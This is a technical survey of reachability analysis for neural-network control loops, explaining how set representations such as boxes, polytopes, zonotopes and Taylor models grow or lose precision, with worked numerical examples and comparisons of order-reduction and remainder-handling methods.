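# Exact and over-approximate reachable sets of neural control loops, and how their descriptions grow

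## Reachable sets of neural control loops and the size of their descriptions

Reachability analysis finds every state that a dynamical system can enter from a given set of starting states. Engineers use it to prove that a car will keep its distance or a drone will hold its altitude from any of those starting states. They have applied it to conventional controllers for decades and to neural network controllers since the late 2010s. The computation moves the whole set of states forward one time step at a time, and a program must store a finite description of each resulting set. These descriptions tend to get longer with each step, and keeping them short makes them less precise.

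Simulation takes less computation than reachability analysis, but it can miss some of a system's behaviors. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe a system with four operating modes, one of which was reached in only 6 of 5,000 random runs. They also report more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations failed to expose a safety violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily. Maler (2014) explains in *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* that reachability analysis has the effect of running all the simulations at once, because at each time step it collects all the states that any run could be in.

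### The loop

A neural control loop consists of a plant, the physical system, and a controller, which here is a neural network with fixed weights. At regular intervals, called control steps, the controller reads the plant's state and computes an input, which is held constant until the next reading. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruise-control benchmark with a control step of 0.1 seconds. A network with five layers of 20 neurons reads quantities such as the car's speed and the gap to the car in front, and sets the car's acceleration. The lead car brakes, and the task is to show that the gap stays safe for five seconds, or 50 control steps.

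Most plants of practical interest obey differential equations. The simplest case is a linear plant in discrete time:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B f(x(k))

Here x(k) is the state at step k, a vector of n numbers, A and B are fixed matrices, and f is the network. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) adds a known constant to this model. Each hidden layer of f multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies ReLU(x) = max(0, x) to every entry. The output layer omits the ReLU. Since a ReLU is linear on each side of zero, the network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the state space into regions and acts as a different linear function (plus a constant) on each.

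The reachable set at step 0 is the initial set. The reachable set at step k+1 is the set of all points A x + B f(x) with x in the reachable set at step k. An exact method computes this set without approximation. An over-approximation contains the reachable set and possibly other points, and this excess is its conservatism. An inner approximation lies inside the reachable set.

The reachable set of the linear loop above can be computed exactly. *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (2018) gives an algorithm that returns the exact reachable set of a piecewise linear plant with a ReLU controller, but the computation becomes intractable over long intervals. In continuous time, the exact set is computable only in rare special cases, even for a linear plant with no network, according to Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues (2022) in *Fully-Automated Verification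 of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets*.

### Verified, falsified, unknown

If an over-approximation avoids the part of the state space marked unsafe at every step, so does the reachable set inside it, and the loop is safe for the period examined. The test in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) also requires the last computed set to lie inside a goal region.

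If the over-approximation overlaps the unsafe region, the analysis is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states that the loop never enters. Chen and Sankaranarayanan show two versions of an automated insulin controller (a switching algorithm, not a neural network). The analysis proved that the patient's blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours with one version. It could not prove this for the other, but that is not evidence that the patient's glucose would exceed the bound.

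Proving that a loop is unsafe requires an unsafe state that it certainly reaches. Every point in an inner approximation is reachable, so an unsafe point there is enough. Tools for neural loops often look for a single unsafe run instead. CORA, a MATLAB tool that took part in the competition Sasaki and colleagues report on, first runs random simulations. If one violates the specification, CORA recomputes that run with sets, because a plain simulation gives no guarantee about its numerical errors. As an exception to the rule in the last paragraph, an over-approximation that lies wholly inside the unsafe region does prove that the loop is unsafe. This is plausible for a thin tube around one run, but much less so for a set computed from all the initial states.

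A tool such as α,β-CROWN, a widely used network verifier, can therefore return "verified", "falsified" or "unknown" (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*). *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard terms for judging such answers. A method is sound if a property holds whenever the method reports that it does. It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and its reports of violations are always right. Methods that over-approximate can stay sound, but they generally give up completeness for speed.

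In the 2026 competition, CORA verified 14 of 23 benchmark instances (one of them only for a smaller initial set), falsified 7 and left 2 unknown. One of the unknown instances was a spacecraft docking manoeuvre with 40 control steps of one second each. The simulated runs looked stable, but the computed set grew rapidly over time, and after 95 seconds of computation CORA had neither verified nor falsified the instance.

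### Boxes and polytopes

The simplest set a program can store is a box, also called an interval, which has a lower and an upper bound for each state variable and so takes 2n numbers in n dimensions. A polytope is a bounded convex region with flat faces, and it has two standard descriptions. One is a list of linear inequalities that every point in the polytope must satisfy. The other is a list of corners, whose convex hull (the smallest convex set that contains them) is the polytope. Storing m inequalities takes m(n+1) numbers, and storing r corners takes r·n (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021, *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*).

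These descriptions can differ greatly in length for the same set. A box in 12 dimensions, the number of state variables in the competition's quadrotor benchmark, takes 24 numbers to describe by its bounds, 312 by 24 inequalities, and 49,152 by its 4,096 corners. Programs can convert inequalities into corners and back, but Maler notes that the known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

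The size of a description is the number of items the program stores: inequalities or corners for a polytope, pieces for a union, generators for a zonotope (a centre plus a sum of scaled vectors), or terms for a polynomial. This is different from the set's volume in state space, and describing a tiny set can take millions more numbers than describing a huge box.

### The operations of one step

A linear map multiplies every point of a set by a matrix. If a polytope is stored as corners, the program multiplies each corner, and the number of corners stays the same. If it is stored as inequalities, their number also stays the same, provided the matrix is invertible. A rotated box is no longer a box, so the program has to draw a new box around it. The new box takes no more numbers to describe, but it is larger than the rotated one.

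The Minkowski sum adds every point of one set to every point of another. Programs need it when an outside disturbance acts on the plant, and when they treat the controller's output as a separate set. For two boxes, they add the bounds, and the description does not grow. For polytopes, the description grows because adding corners in all combinations gives every candidate for a corner of the sum. A program that keeps all the candidates has, by Maler's count, |P|·|V|^k points after k steps, where |P| and |V| are the numbers of corners of the initial polytope and of the disturbance. For a cube with a cube-shaped disturbance, that is about 8.6 billion points after ten steps. Most of them are not true corners, but removing them takes a lot of computation, and the number of true corners can itself grow faster than linearly. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) identifies the computation this sum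 requires as the drawback of polytopes in reachability analysis. Star sets, which put linear inequalities on the coefficients of a set of vectors, also have growing descriptions. *BDD for Complete Characterization of a Safety Violation in Linear Systems* (2023) observes that each Minkowski sum adds both variables and constraints.

The intersection of two sets contains the points that lie in both. In a neural loop, an exact method uses intersection inside the network to split a set into the part where a neuron's input is negative and the part where it is positive. The intersection of two boxes is a box, so the description doesn't grow. For polytopes stored as inequalities, the program joins the two lists, so their lengths add up. Some of the inequalities may then be redundant, and *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023)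 points out that linear programming can remove those without changing the set. Intersecting polytopes stored as corners takes much more computation.

The union of two sets contains every point that lies in at least one of them. It is usually not convex, even when both sets are convex, so a single box or polytope can rarely equal it. Programs store a union as a list of sets, which grows by the full description of each set added.

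### One step worked through

A small example shows all of this. Let the state have two coordinates and the initial set be the square where both lie between -1 and 1. Let A be the identity matrix, let B feed the control input into the second coordinate, and let the network be a single neuron, f(x) = ReLU(x₁). In one step, the left half of the square stays where it is, while every point in the right half moves up by x₁, which turns that rectangle into a slanted parallelogram. The reachable set is the union of the two pieces, and its upper edge has a dent where they meet.

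A program could store this set in at least three ways: as a list of the two pieces, which is exact; as their convex hull, which fills in the dent; or as a box around them. Computing the range of the network's output, 0 to 1, and adding it to the square by a Minkowski sum gives the same box. The sum drops the link between each state and its control input, so it allows a large input at states where the network's output is zero. Everett and colleagues call the resulting conservatism excessive because a real controller would not apply both extremes of its output at every state.

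Researchers compare such results using a few measures. The volume ratio is the volume of the over-approximation divided by that of the reachable set. The enclosing box widths are the side lengths of the smallest axis-aligned box containing a set. The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the largest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other.

| Set kept after one step | Numbers stored | Area | Volume ratio | Box width | Hausdorff distance to the exact set |
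|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pieces, as corners | 16 | 4 | 1 | 2 by 3 | 0 |
| Convex hull, as corners | 10 | 4.5 | 1.125 | 2 by 3 | 0.41 |
| Box, as bounds | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 2 by 3 | 1 |

The box width is the same in every row, so it does not show the difference, which can still determine whether a step is verified. Suppose the unsafe region is the set of states with x₁ at most 0 and x₂ at least 1.6. The list of pieces and the convex hull do not overlap this region, so the step counts as verified with either description. The box does overlap it, so the answer with the box is "unknown".

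### Growth or swelling

With more neurons and a plant that rotates the state, the next step can cut each piece again, so the list of pieces grows. The 2018 algorithm for piecewise linear plants has this problem, and *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* suggests replacing the pieces with their convex hull, which simplifies the description but over-approximates the reachable set.

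The same trade-off between accuracy and description size occurs without a network. Althoff and colleagues consider a linear plant with a disturbance and track its reachable sets with zonotopes. The number of generators grows linearly with the number of steps, so the memory and time for N steps grow with the square of N. If the program reduces the zonotope to a fixed size at every step, memory and time grow only linearly with N, but the sets become more conservative. Without this reduction, the computed set converges to the true one as the time step shrinks. Reduction generally prevents this convergence because each step encloses the excess from the step before, which is called the wrapping effect. For example, a square that turns by 45 degrees at each step is back where it started after eight steps. A program that encloses it in a new upright box after every turn, using four numbers to describe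 each box, doubles the area each time and ends with 256 times the original area.

For linear plants, Colas Le Guernic observed that consecutive reachable sets share most of their terms, so a program can store them as an unevaluated sum and apply the matrix only to sets of fixed size. Maler reports that a first prototype handled 200 state variables over 1,000 steps within two minutes, without accumulating approximation errors. The method relies on superposition, which means that the effects of the initial state and of the disturbances add up independently. Superposition fails for a ReLU network f because f(x + y) generally differs from f(x) + f(y), so the method does not carry over to a neural loop as a whole.

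A program can also postpone the enclosing by bounding a single large function made of T copies of the loop, instead of bounding one step T times. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) lists several papers that explore the trade-off between how much computation these two methods need and how tight their bounds are. In the second method, most of the size is in the function rather than in the stored set, but the program still has to handle it.

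At each control step, either the description of the reachable set grows or the program discards detail and the set itself gets larger. In a neural loop, this enlargement also compounds. Everett and colleagues point out that the usual linear bounds on a network become loose when the set of input states is large, so enlarging the set at one step loosens the bounds on the controller at the next.

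## Zonotopes and the first order reductions, 1998 to 2010

Boxes have short descriptions but swell, while polytopes can stay exact but soon take too much computation. Researchers working on linear systems found a compromise in the zonotope, whose description grows slowly and which a program can shorten by as much or as little as the user wants. A zonotope in n dimensions consists of a centre c plus p vectors, called generators, each scaled by its own factor between -1 and 1:

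Z = { c + β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ : -1 ≤ βᵢ ≤ 1 }

The program stores a zonotope as its centre and a generator matrix G, whose p columns are the generators. The order of the zonotope is p/n. In the plane, sweeping a line segment along the first generator in the direction of the second gives a parallelogram, and sweeping that along the third gives a hexagon. A box is a zonotope of order 1 whose generators lie along the coordinate axes.

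Geometers had studied zonotopes for decades before Kühn (1998) introduced them to numerical analysis in *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect*. Kühn aimed to enclose the states of a system over thousands of steps without the wrapping effect, which can occur even in a stable system. If the turning square from the previous section also shrinks by 10% at each step, then after 20 steps the true set is 12% as wide as the original square, but the last upright box is about 124 times as wide.

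### Linear maps and Minkowski sums

Both operations that a linear plant needs are exact for zonotopes. To apply a matrix M, the program multiplies the centre and every generator by M, which leaves the number of generators unchanged. To add two zonotopes by a Minkowski sum, it adds the centres and writes the two generator matrices side by side:

M Z = (Mc, MG)

Z₁ ⊕ Z₂ = (c₁ + c₂, [G₁ G₂])

Le Guernic, Girard and Maler (2006), in *Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Inputs*, write the linear plant as x(k+1) = Φx(k) + u(k), where u(k) can be any point of a fixed set U. The reachable set at step k+1 is Φ times the set at step k, plus U. If the initial set and U each have n generators, every step adds n more, so the zonotope has n(k+1) generators after k steps. For the cube with a cube-shaped disturbance in the previous section, this gives 33 generators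 after ten steps. Including the centre, the program stores 102 numbers instead of billions of candidate corners.

Boxes and ellipsoids are each closed under only one of the two operations, linear maps and sums. A linear map can turn a box into a shape that is not a box. The sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, and Kousik, Dai and Gao (2021) note in *Ellipsotopes* that enclosing the sum in a new ellipsoid can quickly make the reachable sets conservative. General polytopes are closed under both operations, but Scott, Raimondo and colleagues (2016) write in *Constrained zonotopes* that computing with them is very demanding and numerically unstable above about five dimensions. They compared methods for estimating a system's state from measurements. In two dimensions, an exact polytope method took 148.1 milliseconds per step, while a looser zonotope method of order 5 took 0.60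 milliseconds. On most random systems with four or more dimensions, the polytope method could not get past the fourth step within 20 minutes.

Zonotopes are always convex and symmetric about their centre, and the intersection of two zonotopes is generally not a zonotope. Scott and colleagues introduced constrained zonotopes to solve the intersection problem. Listing a zonotope's faces can also take far more space than listing its generators. In three dimensions, for example, 33 generators can produce 1,056 faces. Zonotopes therefore save the most space when the program can work with the generators throughout.

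### Kühn's cascade

Even linear growth makes long computations slow, so programs use order reduction, which encloses a zonotope in another with fewer generators. The crudest reduction encloses the whole zonotope in a box whose half-width along each axis is the sum of the absolute values of the generators' entries in that coordinate.

Kühn divides the generators into m blocks of n each and orders the blocks by size. With two blocks, the program normally boxes the newly added generators together with the small block and leaves the large block unchanged. Once the small block and the new generators together are as large as the large block, the program boxes everything into a single block and starts again with an empty small one. With more blocks, the same process happens at several levels, which is why Kühn calls the method a cascade. If the program instead always boxed the new generators into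 the smaller of two blocks, the excess would grow exponentially, because the blocks would alternate as the smaller one and each would be boxed every second step on average.

The paper also proves a bound on the excess. Suppose that the generators added at each step have size at most δ and that products of successive matrices stay bounded. The Hausdorff distance between the reduced and the unreduced zonotope after k steps is then at most

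δ · C₁ · exp(C₂ · k^(1/m))

where C₁ and C₂ do not depend on k. With m = 1 this is ordinary exponential growth, and larger values of m slow it down. Storage and computing time per step are proportional to m.

Kühn tested the cascade on a repeating sequence of six maps of the plane that together return every point to where it started. The best-known earlier method encloses the set in a rotated box at each step. Here its boxes double in radius every six steps, so after 1,000 steps they are about 10⁵⁰ times too large. With m = 10, or 20 generators, the cascade produced no visible excess over the same 1,000 steps.

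### Girard's reduction

In 2005 Antoine Girard used zonotopes to compute reachable sets of uncertain linear systems. The reduction method now known by Girard's name is simpler than the cascade. Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff, in *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes*, set it out in a form that works for any target order ρ:

1. For each generator g, compute ‖g‖₁ - ‖g‖∞, the sum of the absolute values of its entries minus the largest of them.
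2. Keep the (ρ - 1)n generators with the highest scores.
3. Add up the absolute values of the remaining generators, coordinate by coordinate. This gives the half-widths δ₁, …, δₙ of a box around the surplus.
4. Replace the surplus by n generators along the axes, with lengths δ₁, …, δₙ.

The result has at most ρn generators. A generator parallel to an axis has a score of zero, and boxing it doesn't enlarge the set because it is already a side of a box. A generator with a high score is both long and slanted, so boxing it would enlarge the set a lot.

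A zonotope in the plane with generators (2, 1), (1, 2), (0.3, 0.3), (0.3, -0.3), (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, -0.2) has order 3, and the target order is 2. The scores are 1, 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, so the program keeps the first two generators and boxes the other four. The absolute values of those four add up to 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9 in the first coordinate, and also to 0.9 in the second. The box therefore replaces the four generators with (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9).

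The area of a plane zonotope is four times the sum of |det(gᵢ, gⱼ)| over all pairs of generators. Here the reduction increases it from 28.28 to 36.84, or by 30%. The smallest upright box around the set still extends 3.9 from the centre in each coordinate, because boxing preserves the sums that determine these widths. A program that checks only upper and lower limits on each state variable would therefore give the same result before and after the reduction.

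If the plant then rotates the set by 45 degrees, the four surplus generators would have extended 0.71 from the centre in each coordinate, but the two that replaced them extend 1.27. Boxing therefore first loosens the limits on the state variables one step after the reduction.

Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, give a formula for this delayed cost. If M is the next linear map, the cost of boxing a generator g is

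‖ |M| |g| ‖₁ - ‖ M g ‖₁

where the bars around M and g mean that the program takes the absolute value of every entry. The formula gives zero when M is the identity, which is the situation immediately after the reduction. It also gives zero for a quarter turn, which maps the box onto itself. For the 45-degree turn, the costs of the four surplus generators add up to 2.55 - 1.41, or about 1.13. This is exactly the amount by which the two half-widths together increase. Girard's score takes no account of M, so it ranks the generators in the same order whatever the plant does next.

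### Other rankings and other boxes

Combastel had published a similar reduction in 2003, in *A State Bounding Observer Based on Zonotopes*. It ranks generators by their Euclidean length, ‖g‖₂, and boxes the shortest. In the example, this makes the same choice as Girard's score. The two rankings differ for long generators that lie along an axis. Between (1, 0) and (0.3, 0.3), Girard's method boxes the first, which does not enlarge the set at that step, while Combastel's boxes the second because it is shorter.

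The box around the surplus doesn't have to be upright. In 2017 Kopetzki and colleagues proposed choosing its axes by principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of finding the directions in which a set of vectors is most spread out. If S is the matrix of surplus generators, the program computes S Sᵀ, takes its eigenvectors as the columns of a rotation matrix U, and replaces the surplus by

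U · box(Uᵀ S)

PCA reduction rotates the surplus generators into the new axes, encloses them in a box and rotates the box back. For two surplus generators (0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4), which point in nearly the same direction, the set they span has an area of 0.28. An upright box around it has an area of 1.96, and the PCA box has an area of 0.56. PCA does not help in the six-generator example, because S Sᵀ is 0.23 times the identity matrix and every direction is equally good by this criterion. A box turned by 45 degrees would have an area of 2.00 there, compared with 3.24 for an upright one, but the eigenvectors do not determine that angle.

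The sides of the enclosing shape don't have to be perpendicular either. Althoff (2010), in *Reachability Analysis and its Application to the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Cars*, reduces a zonotope to a parallelotope, the n-dimensional version of a parallelogram. As Kopetzki and colleagues describe it, the program takes n of the generators as the columns of a matrix A and computes A · box(A⁻¹Z). It tries many choices of generators and keeps the parallelotope with the smallest volume. The number of choices can be large, since there are 43,758 ways to pick 10 generators out of 18. Scott and colleagues found this search too slow for their higher-dimensional experiments.

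Their alternative removes surplus generators by lengthening others, which Krsmanović and colleagues call absorption. The program first picks n linearly independent generators as a basis T, using Gauss-Jordan elimination. It then writes a surplus generator v in terms of this basis, as r = T⁻¹v, and replaces T and v together by

T (I + diag|r|)

The reduction multiplies each basis generator tᵢ by 1 + |rᵢ| and removes v. The new parallelotope has volume 2ⁿ|det T| · (1+|r₁|)…(1+|rₙ|), while the set spanned by T and v has volume 2ⁿ|det T| · (1+|r₁|+…+|rₙ|). The program absorbs the generator with the smallest difference between these volumes, and repeats this until it has removed enough generators.

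In the example, the basis vectors are (2, 1) and (1, 2). The generator (0.2, 0.1) is a tenth of the first, so absorbing it doesn't change the set. The next best generator to absorb is (0.3, 0.3), the sum of a tenth of each basis vector. Absorbing both generators leaves (2.4, 1.2), (1.1, 2.2), (0.3, -0.3) and (0.1, -0.2). The table compares this result with boxing and also shows the two sets that result if the program reduces to order 1.

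| Set | Generators | Area | Half-widths of upright box | Half-widths after a 45-degree turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 28.28 | 3.90 and 3.90 | 2.12 and 4.95 |
| Four boxed | 4 | 36.84 | 3.90 and 3.90 | 2.69 and 5.52 |
| Two absorbed | 4 | 28.40 | 3.90 and 3.90 | 2.26 and 4.95 |
| All six boxed | 2 | 60.84 | 3.90 and 3.90 | 5.52 and 5.52 |
| Four absorbed | 2 | 30.71 | 4.83 and 4.77 | 2.26 and 6.79 |

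With four generators, absorption is better than boxing here, both on area and after the turn. With two, the better choice depends on what the user needs, because the absorbed set has about half the area of the box but extends further along both axes. If the unsafe region were x₁ ≥ 4.5 and the centre lay at the origin, the box would be enough to prove the step safe, but the absorbed set would not.

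### A fixed, low order

The early papers fixed a small order in advance. Kühn gives 3 to 15 blocks as typical and reports that the enclosures hardly improve beyond a certain number. With 15 blocks, the cascade followed the Hénon map, a nonlinear map of the plane, for more than 33,000 steps. For the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three state variables, adding blocks beyond a small number did not improve the result. Combastel used five blocks of three generators in simulations with three state variables. Scott and colleagues used order 5 for their zonotope methods, the fastest of which took 3.4 milliseconds per step in ten dimensions.

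Zonotopes also worked for much larger systems. In 2007, Althoff, Stursberg and Buss computed reachable sets in up to 100 dimensions within a few seconds, even with system matrix entries known only to within intervals (*Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters and Inputs*).

These results supported using a fixed low order, but only under narrow test conditions. Kühn's initial sets had radii of 10⁻⁶ or less, so even the nonlinear maps acted on them almost linearly. Combastel's program intersected its zonotope with a new measurement at every step, which can remove excess from earlier reductions. A program that verifies a control loop in advance has no such measurements. Combastel did not measure the excess, but suggested doing so to compare reduction methods.

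Kühn proposed varying the number of blocks during the computation, rather than keeping the order fixed, to find the point where adding more stops helping. The bound for the cascade still grows with the number of steps for any fixed m. In a neural loop, the controller's ReLU layers add generators at every control step, so a program that keeps the order fixed must discard more of them each time than it would with a linear plant alone.

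## Taylor models and the truncation of their terms, 1998 to 2016

A nonlinear plant can turn a square of starting states into a crescent after a few time steps. A zonotope is convex, so one that encloses the crescent must also include the hollow. Taylor models can represent the curved shape because they use polynomials, whereas a zonotope has only linear terms. Berz and Makino (1998) applied them to differential equations in *Verified Integration of ODEs and Flows Using Differential Algebraic Methods*. Neumaier (2002), in *Taylor forms*, credits the idea to Lanford around 1980 and notes that mathematical physicists published a detailed version in 1984. Berz's group popularised its own version from 1996 through COSY INFINITY, a software package for particle beam physics.

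A Taylor model consists of a polynomial p and an interval I, the remainder. It encloses a function f over a domain D if

f(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in D

In reachability analysis, x is a run's initial state and f(x) is its state some time later. A program keeps one pair (p, I) for each state variable and usually rescales x so that each entry lies between -1 and 1. In *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems* (2012), Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan pointed out that the model describes a zonotope if p has only constant and linear terms.

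The polynomials share their variables, so a Taylor model preserves dependencies between quantities that a box loses. Suppose x lies between -1 and 1, the controller sets u = -0.5x, and the next state is x + u. With boxes, adding the intervals [-1, 1] and [-0.5, 0.5] gives [-1.5, 1.5], as if the loop were unstable. With Taylor models, adding the polynomials x and -0.5x gives 0.5x, which lies between -0.5 and 0.5.

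### Arithmetic and integration

To add two Taylor models, a program adds the polynomials and adds the remainders. Multiplication is more complicated:

(p₁, I₁) · (p₂, I₂) = (p₁p₂ - r, B(p₁)I₂ + B(p₂)I₁ + I₁I₂ + B(r))

Here B(p) is an interval that contains every value of p on the domain, and r is the sum of the terms of p₁p₂ of degree greater than a chosen k. This k is called the order of the Taylor model and is unrelated to the order of a zonotope.

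Composition substitutes one model into another, and it is valid only if the domain of the outer model contains every value of the inner one. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, give an example that violates this condition. They substitute a model of cos x, whose values go up to 1, into a degree-2 model of eˣ that is valid on [-0.69, 0.69]. At x = 0 the result is [2.339, 2.662], which does not contain the correct value, e ≈ 2.718. Extending the outer model's domain to [-1, 1] makes the enclosure valid but increases the outer remainder from ±0.112 to ±0.454.

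To integrate a differential equation dx/dt = F(x) over a time step, the program uses the Picard operator, which turns a candidate solution g into another one:

P(g)(x₀, t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ F(g(x₀, s)) ds

The true solution is the only function that P leaves unchanged. The program starts with g = x₀, applies P repeatedly and drops all terms above degree k, until the polynomial stops changing. For dx/dt = 1 + x² and k = 4, Chen and colleagues obtain

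p = x₀ + t + x₀²t + x₀t² + t³/3

The program then picks a trial remainder I and applies P to p + I. If the result lies inside p + I, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solution does too. If not, the program tries a wider remainder or a shorter step. In the example, x₀ lies between 0 and 0.5 and t goes up to 0.2. The trial remainder [-1, 1] gives [-0.6, 0.82], which lies inside it, so the test succeeds. Repeating this with tight bounds shrinks the remainder towards [0, 0.031], while the polynomial's actual error is at most 0.0093.

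A second program can repeat this check without information about how the first one found the remainder. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) bases a proof format on this check. Each proof contains a Taylor model for each time step and the data needed to confirm its remainder.

### Counting and cutting terms

A polynomial in n variables has up to C(n+k, k) terms of degree k or less. For k = 4, that is 210 terms with six variables and 1,820 with twelve. Since each state variable has its own polynomial, a full description takes 1,260 coefficients with six variables and 21,840 with twelve. Neumaier notes that sparse problems, in which many terms never occur, can need far fewer.

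Multiplying two degree-4 polynomials in twelve variables gives a degree-8 polynomial with up to 125,970 terms, so programs cut terms as part of the arithmetic itself. The usual method is truncation, which removes every term above the degree limit. A program can also apply a cutoff, which removes terms of any degree whose coefficients are below a threshold in magnitude. This test is sensible on the rescaled domain because no term there can exceed its coefficient in magnitude. The program can also remove selected terms from a finished model. For example, to intersect a Taylor model with another set, Chen and colleagues can move all its nonlinear terms into the remainder, which leaves a zonotope. In each case, the program adds the range of the removed terms to the remainder so that the model still encloses the function.

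For example, squaring 1 + x + 0.1x² gives

1 + 2x + 1.2x² + 0.2x³ + 0.01x⁴

With x between -1 and 1 and a degree limit of 2, the last two terms become the remainder. The cubic term contributes [-0.2, 0.2] and the quartic term [0, 0.01], which add up to [-0.2, 0.21]. The true range of the two terms together is [-0.19, 0.21]. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range because it bounds x³ and x⁴ as if they could vary independently.

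If the program instead keeps terms up to degree 4 and applies a cutoff of 0.05, it removes only the quartic term. The remainder is then [0, 0.01], which is 41 times narrower, but the program has to store one more term. On a smaller domain, with x between -0.1 and 0.1, the degree limit of 2 leaves a remainder of about ±0.0002, a thousand times smaller than before. The errors from even a small cutoff can add up when it removes many terms. Removing a thousand terms with coefficients just under 10⁻⁷ can widen the remainder by almost 10⁻⁴ on each side.

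### Remainders as plain intervals

Without order reduction, a zonotope's description gets longer at every step, whereas that of a Taylor model with a fixed degree limit stops getting longer once all its possible terms are present. A long computation widens the Taylor model's remainder instead.

The simplest method treats the remainder as a box and encloses it in a new box after every step. For a linear plant that multiplies the state by a matrix T at each step, this multiplies the box's widths by |T|, the matrix of the absolute values of T's entries. If T rotates the plane by 45 degrees, the remainder widens by a factor of 1.41 per step. This is the same wrapping effect, although it starts with a very small box. Neumaier therefore rejects as unfounded Berz's claim that Taylor models practically eliminate wrapping.

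Nonlinear plants have the same problem. Neher and colleagues integrated u′ = v, v′ = u² from a square 0.1 wide, using degree 3 and steps of 0.1. After one step, the model was

u = 0.904667 + 1.01a + 0.1b + [-0.00005, 0.00008]

v = -0.909333 + 0.19a + 1.01b + 0.1a² + [-0.00018, 0.00016]

where a and b are the deviations of the starting state from the centre of the square. Both remainders roughly doubled in width at the second step.

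### Shrink wrapping

Berz and Makino's first remedy, shrink wrapping, enlarges the polynomial until it covers the remainder, and then deletes the remainder. As Neher and colleagues describe it, the program works as follows:

1. Set the constant terms aside.
2. Multiply the model by the inverse of the matrix of its linear terms, so that the linear part becomes simply a, b and so on.
3. Find bounds s for the nonlinear terms, t for their derivatives and d for the remainder, and compute q = 1 + d/((1 - s)(1 - t)).
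4. Multiply the original non-constant terms by q and put the constants back.

Their example is the pair u = 2 + 4a + 0.5a² + [-0.2, 0.2] and v = 1 + 3b + ab + [-0.1, 0.1]. After step 2, the bounds are s = t = 1/3 and d = 0.05, so q = 1.1125. The new model has the same terms as the old one and no remainder. The width of the range grows from 8.4 to 8.9 for u and from 8.2 to 8.9 for v.

Neumaier points out that after a program uses shrink wrapping once, the polynomials are no longer functions of the starting state. Shrink wrapping can also fail because step 2 inverts the matrix of the linear part. If the plant contracts much faster in one direction than in another, this matrix becomes nearly singular and q becomes very large.

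Taylor models can work very well when the plant neither contracts nor expands strongly. Neumaier reports that COSY followed a detailed model of an asteroid's motion for ten years. AWA, an interval-based program, reached only one year on a much simpler orbit problem. COSY was four orders of magnitude more accurate than AWA on that simpler problem, but over 1,000 times slower.

### Preconditioning

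Preconditioning avoids the nearly singular matrix by storing the set as a composition of two Taylor models. The right model turns the original variables into intermediate coordinates, and the left model turns those coordinates into states. Only the left model has to go through the differential equation. After each step, the program rearranges the two:

1. Factor the matrix of the left model's linear terms as QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, and R is triangular.
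2. Keep only the constant terms and Q in the left model.
3. Move everything else, including the nonlinear terms and the remainder, into the right model.
4. Bound the values of the right model and rescale them to lie between -1 and 1.

The inverse of Q is its transpose, so the program can compute it safely however unevenly the plant contracts. *Recent Advances in the Validated Integration of ODEs*, by Makino and Berz, discusses other choices of axes, such as ones that follow the trajectory.

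Neher and colleagues compared the methods on linear plants with three state variables, each starting between 0.999 and 1.001. The table gives their bounds on the first variable after 100 time units, with degree 12.

| Plant | Plain intervals | Shrink wrapping | QR preconditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | ±7.9 × 10³⁶ | 1.492 to 1.495 | 1.492 to 1.495 |
| Contraction | ±3.7 × 10²² | ±1.5 × 10¹¹¹ | 0.1456 to 0.1473 |
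| Both | ±9.2 × 10⁴³ | ±1.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 1.346 to 1.349 |

In the contraction example, shrink wrapping failed because one direction shrinks by a factor of about 10³³. Plain intervals also failed, which is more surprising because a simple interval method succeeded on the same plant. Neher and colleagues could not explain why plain intervals failed.

Preconditioning takes time to improve the enclosure. In the nonlinear example, the remainder of u after two steps was 2.7 times as wide with preconditioning as with plain intervals. Over a longer run, preconditioned Taylor models of degree 18 followed the system to time 6, while AWA could not continue past 3.75. Preconditioning also enlarges the set that each step must cover, because the left model must be valid for the whole box around the right model's values. Programs often take shorter steps as a result.

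### Symbolic remainders

A program can also postpone boxing the remainders. Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2016) introduced a technique for doing this for plants in *Decomposed Reachability Analysis for Nonlinear Systems*. The program stores a remainder box J and the matrix of the next step side by side instead of multiplying them. At each later step, it multiplies the stored matrix by the new linear part and adds a fresh box, which includes the effects of nonlinear terms, to the list. It computes an interval from the list only when it needs one.

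Each stored pair of a matrix and a box describes a zonotope with n generators, so the whole list describes a zonotope that gains n generators per step. With twelve state variables, each pair takes 168 numbers. After 130 steps, the list holds 21,840 numbers, as many as the full set of degree-4 polynomials. The program must update every stored matrix at each step, so the total work grows with the square of the number of steps.

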